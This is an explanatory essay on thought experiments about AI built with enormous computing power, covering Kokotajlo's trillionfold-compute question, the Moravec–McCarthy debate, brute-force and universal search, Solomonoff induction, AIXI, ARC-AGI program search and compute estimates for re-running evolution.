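# Thought experiments about AI with enormous computing power

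## The question and the terms it needs

In some thought experiments about artificial intelligence (AI), people imagine running a method they already know how to write down on a computer far more powerful than any that exists, and ask what would come out. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) asks whether the methods of the time would have produced transformative AI by the end of 2020 if computers had been a trillion times faster in the years up to then. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who answer yes believe that the field lacked computing power, while those who answer no believe that it lacked something else, presumably ideas. The difference matters to forecasters because they can extrapolate trends in the supply of computing power but can't predict when a discovery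 will happen.

### Compute, training and loss

An algorithm is a procedure definite enough for a machine to follow. Compute is the amount of calculation used for a task. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. The "12 OOMs" in Kokotajlo's title are twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion.

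Most current AI systems are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, a program runs it on an example, measures how wrong the output is, slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. The measure of error is called the loss. A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. If the model gave the true next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, which in base two is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. Researchers average this loss over text that the model has not seen, and lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes the loss as a measure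 of how well a model can compress text. He also notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training.

The transformer is the network design used in GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in 2020, and in most of its successors. At each point in a passage, it can draw directly on all the earlier tokens to predict the next one. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a transformer's loss from its size, data and compute.

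GPT-3 is also an example of how people count training compute. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, counts two operations per parameter per token for making a prediction and four more for working out the corrections, six in total. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, and multiplying these two numbers by six gives about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

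### The argument and its four parts

Each argument starts with an algorithm that somebody could write down today, a budget of compute C, some data (or a simulated environment, for methods that learn by acting) and an objective, which is the quantity the program is to raise or lower. The main premise is that this algorithm, run with budget C on that data for that objective, would produce intelligence. A further premise, often unstated, is that everything except C is already available. If both premises hold, only compute is missing and no new idea is needed.

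Any of the four parts can fail while the rest hold. The algorithm, for example, may not benefit from more compute. Fitting a straight line to a set of points is a known algorithm, but it finds the best line almost immediately, and a trillion times more compute would return the same line. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that the chosen method keeps improving with more compute and doesn't level off before it reaches intelligence.

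A method that would eventually succeed may still need more compute than the budget allows. One such method is to try every possible program until one passes a test. There are 2^n programs of n bits, so every extra bit doubles the work. A trillion is about 2^40, so a trillion times more compute lengthens the programs within reach by 40 bits, or five characters of text. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) described a way around this difficulty. The number of possible assemblies grows exponentially with the number of components, but a designer who builds small subassemblies and then combines them faces an effort that grows roughly in proportion to the number of stages. The product is clumsier than the optimum, but Moravec thought that evolution had worked this way, from atoms and amino acids up to cells, organs and animals. Whether more compute helps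 therefore depends a good deal on whether the problem has such stages and whether the algorithm can find them.

Faster chips do not solve the shortage of training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study of how to divide a given compute budget between a bigger model and more text, estimates that a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on 292 trillion tokens. That is nearly a thousand times as many as GPT-3 trained on, and the run would use less than 2 × 10^28 FLOP, far below the budget in Kokotajlo's question.

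The objective is the easiest of the four to overlook. A program that drives down its loss gets better at predicting text, but it does not necessarily get more intelligent. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported figures that illustrate the difference in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them, with a loss of 0.876, but scores only 137. Kaplan attributes the higher scores of o1 and o3 to heavy reinforcement learning, a later stage of training with a different objective, which rewards a model for results such as a solved problem.

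Another question is what a capable system would do. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. The objective in its code may only roughly match those aims, and more computing power does not correct the mismatch.

Even a sound argument of this kind would show only that compute is enough, not that ideas are useless. An idea that cuts the required compute by a factor of a million helps as much as a computer that is a million times faster.

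### Three sizes of budget

"Enormous" computing power can mean very different amounts, up to unlimited compute. There are questions that no finite computer can answer in general, such as whether a given program will eventually stop (the halting problem). Arbital's *Hypercomputer*, an entry in an online reference work, uses that name for an imaginary device that could answer such questions, and says we shouldn't expect to find one in the physical universe. People reason about it anyway because it separates not knowing how to do a task at all from not knowing how to do it with limited computing power. If no one can write a program for a task even assuming unlimited compute, we are certainly missing an idea. If someone can, we have the idea in at least a crude form, but we can't infer from this when a usable version will arrive.

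A budget can also be finite and still physically impossible. In *Unphysically large finite computer*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) guesses that a clever civilization might get about 10^100 computations out of our universe. The search through all programs described above would use these up by the time it reached programs of about 332 bits, or some 41 characters, even if each trial took a single operation. Yudkowsky writes that a program that needs vastly more than this is, for practical purposes, in the same position as one that needs a hypercomputer. A finite budget still has the technical advantage of avoiding the mathematical traps of infinite quantities. But it supports the same sort of conclusion, which is about what we understand and not about dates.

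Only a compute budget that is very large but perhaps reachable can help predict when advanced AI will arrive. Kokotajlo grants that some amount of compute would surely be enough, partly because of theorems that neural networks can approximate any function. He sees the dispute as whether an amount that is "large but not too large" would be enough, and proposes to draw the line at 10^35 FLOP, roughly a trillion times GPT-3's compute. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) built a forecast on budgets of this size. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the method estimates how much compute transformative AI would take with 2020 algorithms, and then when somebody could afford that much. Cotra's median estimate of the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution is higher, at about 10^41 FLOP, according to the French AI safety organization CeSIA.

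These numbers are easier to grasp as running times. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data center has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. *Largest AI Data Center* gives the H100's specified peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second in low-precision arithmetic. Real training runs fall short of that peak, so the times below are, if anything, too short.

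| Training run or estimate | FLOP | Time at the largest data center |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 4 minutes |
| Grok 4, the largest known training run | 5 × 10^26 | 4 days |
| GPT-3 times a trillion, rounded | 10^35 | 2.3 million years |
| All animal brains over evolution | 10^41 | 2.3 trillion years |

All the AI chips sold through 2025, equivalent to 20.2 million H100s, would together take about 79,000 years to perform 10^35 FLOP. The figure is "perhaps reachable" because training compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest run would pass 10^35 FLOP in about twelve years. That run would use two hundred million times as much compute as Grok 4's, and it is doubtful that the trend can continue that far. Many arguments go wrong because they switch between different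 amounts of compute without saying so. A theorem about what networks could do with unlimited compute does not show what they could do with 10^35 FLOP, and a thought experiment about a run that no one could finish before the stars burn out is poor evidence about the next decade.

### Moravec and McCarthy

Both answers to the question are much older than GPT-3. Moravec wrote the 1976 essay as a doctoral student at Stanford, and argued that AI had made poor progress because its machines were about a million times too weak. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations per second, each on a whole million-pixel image. The laboratory's PDP-10 computer needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times slower. He also calculated that the brain's 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, had about a million times the computing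 power of the PDP-10. Moravec concluded from the falling price of electronics that the gap could close in ten years.

The essay contains a small version of the thought experiment. Moravec wrote that there are "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", but that the machines of the day were too slow to run them. He compared the problem to early aviation, where flying with too little power was extremely hard, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers could refine the wings afterward. He also expected fast machines to lead to new ideas, so his position was subtler than faith in hardware alone. Researchers could test rival schemes that were then impractical and use the results to find better ones. In the closing pages, headed "Bombast", he attacked colleagues who hoped to discover the laws of intelligence before building the machine.

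John McCarthy, who had named the field, was one of those colleagues. An unsigned file in his directory on the Stanford laboratory's computer, dated seventeen days after the essay, contains a reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would give human-level intelligence even with a billion times more power, a thousand times what Moravec had asked for. He also thought that existing computers, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false", arguing that if a brute-force method for vision existed, somebody could demonstrate it on existing computers, though slowly. By Moravec's own figures, a complete analysis of a single picture would take a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, or less than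 two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

I think that is a good argument against the word "known". It is a weaker objection to the rest of the essay, because a researcher who waits two days for each result will not try many schemes.

McCarthy kept to this view for three decades. In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". Moravec had found those same machines a million times too slow. McCarthy added that when a computer needs a great deal of calculation to match a person at a task, its programmers do not understand how to do the task efficiently. McCarthy's example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion, which made up for missing understanding with many millions of times as much computation. Moravec answered this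 view in a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, allowing that existing hardware might plausibly be enough for reasoning but calling the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

The two positions could both be true. Known methods might succeed with enough compute, and old computers might succeed with good enough methods. McCarthy's position has less support so far, because nobody has written a program that achieves AI on an old computer. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about three trillion years on a PDP-10 doing a million operations a second. That does not refute McCarthy, whose claim was about undiscovered programs, but it does mean that today's AI came from an approach closer to Moravec's.

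Researchers have also moved from one view to the other during their careers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled that in about 2011 the field seemed to need better algorithms, and a computer ten times bigger would have been hard to put to use, but that after the GPT-3 paper he knew exactly what to do with one (quoted in Willison, 2024).

By late 2026 the emphasis had shifted again, at least at Anthropic. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had dominated the recent growth in what models can do, and most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as 机器之心 reported. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories use so much of it for experiments,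 generating data and reinforcement learning.

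## What unlimited computing power would solve

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay about the Automaton Chess-Player, a publicly exhibited machine that seemed to play chess by clockwork. Poe correctly argued that a person was hiding inside, but he also wrongly argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows from the last, whereas "No one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other." The opponent chooses freely, and Poe could not see how a mechanism could select a reply.

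A mechanism doesn't need to know the opponent's choice if it can prepare for all of them. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how. From the current position, the machine lists every legal move, then every reply, and so on until each line of play ends. Every line does end, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. The machine marks each final position +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won, and then works backward:

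f(P) = the highest f(MP) if White is to move, and the lowest f(MP) if Black is to move

Here P is a position, M is a legal move, MP is the position after that move, and f is the value of a position. Once the machine has worked the values back to the current position, it plays the move with the best value, and no opponent can force a worse result.

Shannon estimated that a chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10^120 lines. He wrote that calculating the first move at a million lines a second would take more than 10^90 years, though the division gives about 10^106. He also considered a "dictionary" with the right move for every possible position, which would need about 10^43 entries. There are 10^77 times as many lines as positions because many lines pass through the same positions, so evaluating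 each position only once would avoid most of the work.

The search tree defines a perfect move and shows that a machine could find one, but it doesn't show how to find a good move in a few minutes. Shannon proposed looking only a few moves ahead and scoring the positions there by a rough formula, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, plus small corrections. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, needed both faster hardware and better ideas. It examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, which is enough to follow every line for only seven moves, counting both players' moves. Programmers had meanwhile found alpha-beta pruning, which skips a move's remaining replies as soon as one reply shows the move to be worse than another already examined. At best, pruning doubles the depth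 of the search.

### Searching through all programs

Shannon's method works because somebody can write down the rules of chess. A more general method searches through programs instead of moves. The user supplies tests, each made up of an input x_i and the output y_i that the program should give. The search tries programs in order of length and returns the first that passes:

p = the shortest program for which U(p, x_i) = y_i for every test i

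U is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, and U(p, x_i) is its output when it runs p on the input x_i. The search favors short programs because a program that just stores the answers would pass any finite set of tests. Such a program is about as long as the answers, and a much shorter one has to use some pattern in them. Because of the halting problem, the search can't always determine whether a program will run forever, so a usable version also needs a limit on running time.

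Suppose, generously, that generating and testing each candidate program takes a single operation. Then 10^23 operations cover all programs of about 76 bits, and 10^35 cover all programs of about 116 bits, so the trillionfold increase in Kokotajlo's question adds only five bytes to the length of program that can be searched. The Python instruction print('hello') has 14 characters, or 112 bits, so 10^35 operations are just enough to find a program that prints one word. There are about 10^2,400,000 possible one-megabyte programs.

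These figures depend on the programming language. In a language with 128 ready-made operations suited to the task, each operation takes 7 bits, so 116 bits can hold a sequence of 16 operations. That could be a useful program, but the person who chose the 128 operations had already solved part of the problem.

A guided search uses information from failed attempts. If a test shows, for each of the 14 characters of print('hello'), whether the candidate has it right, the search can settle one character at a time. It then needs at most 14 × 256 = 3,584 trials, whereas a blind search might need 5 × 10^33. Neural network training is guided in a similar way, because the error shows which way to adjust each parameter. GPT-3's parameters, at 16 bits each, total 2.8 trillion bits. Training set them all with an amount of compute that would have let a blind search try every combination of 78 bits.

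*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), answers the creationist comparison of evolution to a tornado assembling an airplane in a junkyard. The expected time for the tornado to succeed grows exponentially with the number of parts, whereas simulated evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. This means that the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n^2. But some problems offer no guidance towards a solution. For example, a lock that opens only on the complete combination gives no hint that three of its four digits are right, so no method is better than blind search.

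### Levin, Solomonoff and Hutter

If a search puts a time limit on each program, a low limit misses slow programs that would have worked, while a high one spends most of the computing time on programs that never would. In 1973 Leonid Levin found a way to avoid choosing a limit for any problem where a machine can check a proposed answer. His method, universal search, runs in phases. In phase i it takes every program p whose length ℓ(p) is at most i bits, runs it for 2^(i − ℓ(p)) steps and checks any output. A program therefore gets half as much time for each extra bit of length, and twice as much time in each new phase.

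If no program is the beginning of another, the shares in phase i add up to at most 2^i steps. A program p that finds and checks the answer in t(p) steps will succeed in the first phase where its share reaches t(p), and all the earlier phases together cost no more than that one. This gives a bound on the whole search:

total steps ≤ 4 · 2^ℓ(p) · t(p)

The bound holds for every program p that solves the problem, including the best one, even if nobody has discovered it. Levin's search is therefore as fast as the best possible method, up to a factor that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. If the best program is 1,000 bits (125 characters) long, that factor is about 10^301. In this technical sense, Levin's search is already a nearly optimal method for factoring huge numbers, but such a large slowdown makes it unusable in practice.

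Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from 1964, deals with prediction. Instead of choosing one program that fits the data, it keeps all of them and gives the short ones more weight:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here x is the data so far, written as a string of bits, and ℓ(p) is again the length of program p. M(x) is the probability that U, fed a program made of random coin flips, would print something beginning with x. The predicted probability that the next bit is b is M(xb)/M(x), where xb is x followed by b. Suppose that only two programs fit the data, a 10-bit program that continues with 0 and a 13-bit program that continues with 1. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−13), a ratio of 8 to 1, so the predicted probability that the next bit is 0 is 8/9. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x. *Open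 Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains that this program usually contributes most of the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)).

If some program of ℓ bits generates the entire sequence, that program's term keeps M(x) at 2^(−ℓ) or above, however long x becomes. The predictor's total loss over the whole sequence is therefore at most ℓ bits. If a one-megabyte program produced an endless stream of data, the predictor would lose at most about 8 million bits on it before its errors died away. No real computer can calculate M exactly, because that would require knowing which programs that have not yet printed x will eventually do so. Some programs in the sum might also contain agents with their own aims, so whether to trust the predictions would be a separate problem.

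Solomonoff's predictor only watches. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, added actions and rewards to get an agent now known as AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o and a numerical reward r. Write w for the weight of one complete history:

w = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q that answer the actions a_1 … a_m with o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m

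Each q is a hypothesis about the world, in the form of a program that turns the agent's actions into observations and rewards. The number m is the last step the agent cares about. At step k, AIXI chooses

a_k = arg max(a_k) Σ(o_k r_k) … max(a_m) Σ(o_m r_m) (r_k + … + r_m) · w

The expression resembles Shannon's search tree, with the world in place of the opponent. Each "max" picks the best action at a step, and "arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum. Each Σ sums over the world's possible responses, with w giving likely ones more weight. The sum in parentheses is the reward still to come. AIXI learns by discarding any program q that an observation contradicts.

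Hutter argues that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". But *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as closer to a definition than to an algorithm, since it is only limit-computable. A machine could print better and better guesses at the right action, but nobody could ever tell when the guesses had stopped changing. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) introduced AIXItl, a version that a computer could finish running. It considers only agent programs of at most l bits, allows each one t steps per decision and requires a proof that the program never overestimates its future reward. It then follows whichever program predicts the most reward. By Hutter's measure, AIXItl does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits, with a computation time per decision of the order of t · 2^l.

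AIXItl counts as a known algorithm, but it searches blindly through every program up to l bits long, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with l. If each program gets a trillion steps, 10^35 operations are enough for a single decision with l at about 76 bits. For an agent program the size of GPT-3, the number of operations would include a factor of 2 to the power of 2.8 trillion, a number with more than 800 billion digits.

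### Whether only compute is missing

"Solvable in principle" is a very easy standard to meet, so AIXItl doesn't show that the problem of AI is solved apart from the hardware. Aaronson supposes that two people never exchange more than 10^20 bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with the reply that a particular person would give next. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. The table wouldn't fit into the observable universe, but it is finite, so a program containing it exists. Aaronson uses the example to show that anyone who thinks a machine can't pass the test has to argue about the computing resources required, because computability alone doesn't rule out such a machine. The same reasoning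 applies to every task with a limited number of inputs, including tasks that nobody knows how to automate.

With enough compute, a machine could fill in Shannon's chess dictionary from the rules alone, but no amount of compute would fill in the conversation table, because nobody has written down the rules that determine what the person would say. The program exists as a mathematical object, but it isn't a known algorithm. Some philosophers object even to a completed table. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) argues that code which only retrieves stored answers doesn't solve the problem in any sense relevant to the mind, because it has replaced thinking with memory.

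Complexity theory, the study of how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, supports a deeper objection. Complexity theorists consider the difference between polynomial and exponential growth the substance of a problem, so they think a method that ignores it has skipped the hard part. Aaronson compares it to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. One of his examples is a 1956 letter by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel pointed out that a machine can always decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by checking all 2^n candidates. For n = 1,000, the universe would decay before the machine finished. Gödel asked whether there was a method that took only about n or n^2 steps, which he thought would let machines take over most of a mathematician's reasoning.

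Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in 2026 OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow under an outside force, and Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Written out for a proof checker, such proofs are far longer than the 116 bits that a blind search could cover with 10^35 operations. AI could help find them because its training narrowed the search.

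Aaronson also gives an example of a problem that takes an idea, rather than more compute, to solve. A person can see at once, by counting, that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with one pigeon per hole. Large classes of search algorithms, given the same fact as a logical formula, keep trying arrangements, so the number of steps they need grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A trillion times more compute would therefore let them handle only a few more pigeons.

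This objection has limits. Human intelligence is a problem of one fixed size, while complexity theory describes how the computation required grows as problems get larger, and an exponential method can be practical for small problems. Nobody has shown that intelligence requires exponential effort, and Aaronson sees little hope of proving it when researchers can't even prove that finding answers is harder than checking them (the question of whether P equals NP). Running a program can also take far less computation than finding it. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the suggestion that an efficient program for the Turing test might exist even though finding it would take exponential resources.

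Finally, a search can select programs only by the tests it is given. Checkmate is a complete test of success in chess, but no one has a comparable test for good scientific judgment. With too few tests, the wrong programs can pass. If programs answered yes-or-no questions at random, one in 2^100 would pass a set of 100 questions by luck, or about 65,000 of the 2^116 programs within reach of 10^35 operations. AIXI also needs somebody to define success, by supplying its reward.

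These objections defeat the claim that only computing power is missing, but an unbounded solution is still useful because it removes a confusion. Poe's mistake came from such a confusion. He could not have said how to arrange the gears even with an unlimited number turning at any speed, whereas Shannon could. Some alignment researchers try to clear up the same sort of confusion by first trying to state a safe goal for a machine with unlimited computing power.

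AIXI turned a vague question about what an ideal agent would do into a formula, so critics can now identify exactly what the formula leaves out, including the agent itself. Every hypothesis AIXI considers is a computable program, but AIXI is not computable, so it can't represent itself as a part of the world that could be damaged or changed. Part of the problem would therefore remain unsolved even with unlimited computing power. For the part AIXI does solve, the formula doesn't show when a practical version will be possible. In chess, where the rules provide a perfect test, the practical version took 47 years.

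### Program search on the ARC puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles test program search at a scale that ordinary computers can handle. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced them in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system solves problems it has never seen. Efficiency matters because brute force with unlimited resources could solve any such task without intelligence. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of colored grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The solver is searching for a program, the rule, and can test each candidate against the pairs. Brute-force search could solve some of the original puzzles, and the designers removed all of those from the second version, ARC-AGI-2, according to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

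Case and Danger built a program searcher called AlexNot that uses no neural network. It evolves a population of candidate programs and favors those that compress the examples best. Hand-written detectors for patterns such as movement and counting suggest what to try. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. In 30 seconds, at three billion operations a second, a blind search could try every program up to about 36 bits long, or four and a half characters. AlexNot's results therefore depend mostly on the knowledge built into its detectors, and the limits of that knowledge are a likely reason it didn't score higher. Combined with the neural network that had won the 2025 contest with 24.03%, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which suggests that the two methods solve partly different puzzles.

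ARC-AGI-2 is now close to solved. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system came first in the 2026 results, published on December 4, with 91.25% on the private puzzles. Three other teams also passed 85%. Entries have to run offline on the contest's own hardware within a time limit, so faster machines during solving are unlikely to explain the jump from 24%. Better methods and more training beforehand probably explain most of it.

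The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grid pairs with small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover. Guided program search works here too. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far and use it to plan the next moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself and 95.35% with this method, without any change to its parameters. The method included a second attempt at games that had gone badly, so some of the gain came from extra compute, but second attempts alone would hardly explain such a large difference.

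By December, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Under the standard conditions it had scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. The organizers plan a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones.

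## Running evolution again on a computer

Evolution is a guided search that has already produced human intelligence. Organisms reproduce with random changes, and the ones that reproduce most supply the next generation. A genetic algorithm does the same in software by scoring a population of candidate designs with a fitness function, copying the high scorers with random changes, and repeating. Such programs are easy to write today, so repeating what evolution did might seem to require only a big enough computer.

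Moravec appealed to evolution in 1976, comparing AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave a shorter version of the argument: evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and if it can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

### Two arguments from evolution

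Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, separated two arguments that this short form runs together. The first is about the difficulty of the problem:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it is "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that it doesn't take extraordinary luck.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
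4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The first argument concludes that engineers will produce human-level AI before long, by some method. The second keeps the first two premises but specifies genetic algorithms as the method. Its third premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to run these algorithms, within a human timescale, with as much total selection as natural selection applied in our past. It concludes that such a run would produce human-level intelligence.

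The first argument requires a reason to believe that engineers are at least roughly as good as evolution at solving problems, but not an estimate of compute. Shulman's talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence* gives the examples of fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. These were relatively easy for modern civilization and hard for evolution, because people can plan and use theory while evolution can only try small changes to what already exists. Such examples don't settle whether engineers can match evolution at producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that someone with enough confidence in engineers doesn't need the argument, because such engineers could solve problems that evolution couldn't.

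The second argument is a claim that only compute is missing, so it stands or falls partly on a number.

### How much computation evolution did

Shulman and Bostrom count only the part of evolution that involved nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Engineers can skip evolution's earlier work on cell chemistry, for example, because computers run on electricity. Scoring the candidates is usually the part of a genetic algorithm that takes the most computation. To score a brain design, the program has to let the brain develop, learn and act, so the computation required depends mainly on how many neurons it must simulate.

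There are about 10^19 insects in the world. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, insects would have 10^24 neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans add little to the total, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, or under 10^18 neurons.

To run a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer has to go 10^9 times faster than life did, so it must simulate 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 neurons' worth of activity each second. The remaining factor is the computing power needed to simulate one neuron, which depends on how much detail matters.

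| Neuron model | FLOP per second for one neuron | FLOP per second for the one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neuron (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small even for the model that needs the least computation. They may have subtracted three orders of magnitude for the abstract models without first multiplying by the 1,000 FLOP per second needed to simulate the simple neuron.

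The correction strengthens their conclusion that the hardware was far out of reach. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were gaining a factor of ten every 6.7 years. At that rate, it would take 120 years to reach 10^34 FLOP per second. The largest AI data center today performs about 1.4 × 10^21 low-precision operations per second, which falls short by a factor of seven trillion.

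Cotra's estimate, which forecasters call the evolution anchor, starts from worms instead of insects. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the derivation at length. Neurons appeared some 600 million to a billion years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. There are between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes alive at any time, and Cotra credits each with about 10,000 FLOP per second. Today's seven billion humans, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, add up to a similar total, but for nearly all of evolutionary history there were no humans. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as a nematode:

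10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

This is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, which is 10^34 FLOP per second for a year, or 3 × 10^41 FLOP in total. The agreement is partly luck. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure works out to about 30 FLOP per second per neuron. If simulating a simple neuron takes 1,000 FLOP per second, Shulman and Bostrom's animals would need 3 × 10^44 FLOP.

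The Earth's energy supply limits how much computation evolution could have performed, and this limit can be estimated without a model of neurons. Ege Erdil took this approach in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, and Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. By Landauer's principle, a computer must spend at least about 3 × 10^-23 joules to erase one bit at 3 kelvin, so the budget would allow 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil lowers this figure by about eleven orders of magnitude because one FLOP needs hundreds of erasures, the Earth is a hundred times warmer than 3 kelvin, real organisms use far more energy than the theoretical minimum, and most sunlight does not contribute to evolution. That leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

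Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a human body, assuming that a joule in a person yields more computation than the average joule that reaches the Earth. Their upper limit is about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, or 6 × 10^40 with the efficiency of the brain alone, both slightly below Cotra's figure. These numbers come from an unpolished draft and are hard to reproduce. The stated energy budget adds up to 4 × 10^33 joules over a billion years. A body that uses 100 watts to support a brain of 10^15 FLOP per second gets 10^13 FLOP from each joule, for a total of 4 × 10^46. Reaching 2 × 10^40 requires dividing that total by about two million. Some reduction makes sense, because very little sunlight ends up powering an animal, but the answer then depends mostly on the size of the reduction.

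An energy limit also caps only the computation that animals did. A digital computer may need far more energy to imitate a process than the process itself used. Ahuja and Schmidt, more generally, question measuring evolution in FLOP at all. By Cotra's count, the animals alive at one time perform 10^25 FLOP every second, so the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for training GPT-4 equals about two seconds of evolution. Two seconds of evolution did not produce anything like GPT-4, so at the least, some methods get far more out of a FLOP than evolution did.

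### The cost of a world

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 covers the computation for simulating brains but not their environment. Sempere compares this to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Its makers had to simulate the board as well as the network. Similarly, to calculate how the neurons of evolving animals would fire, a computer needs to simulate some kind of world that stimulates them.

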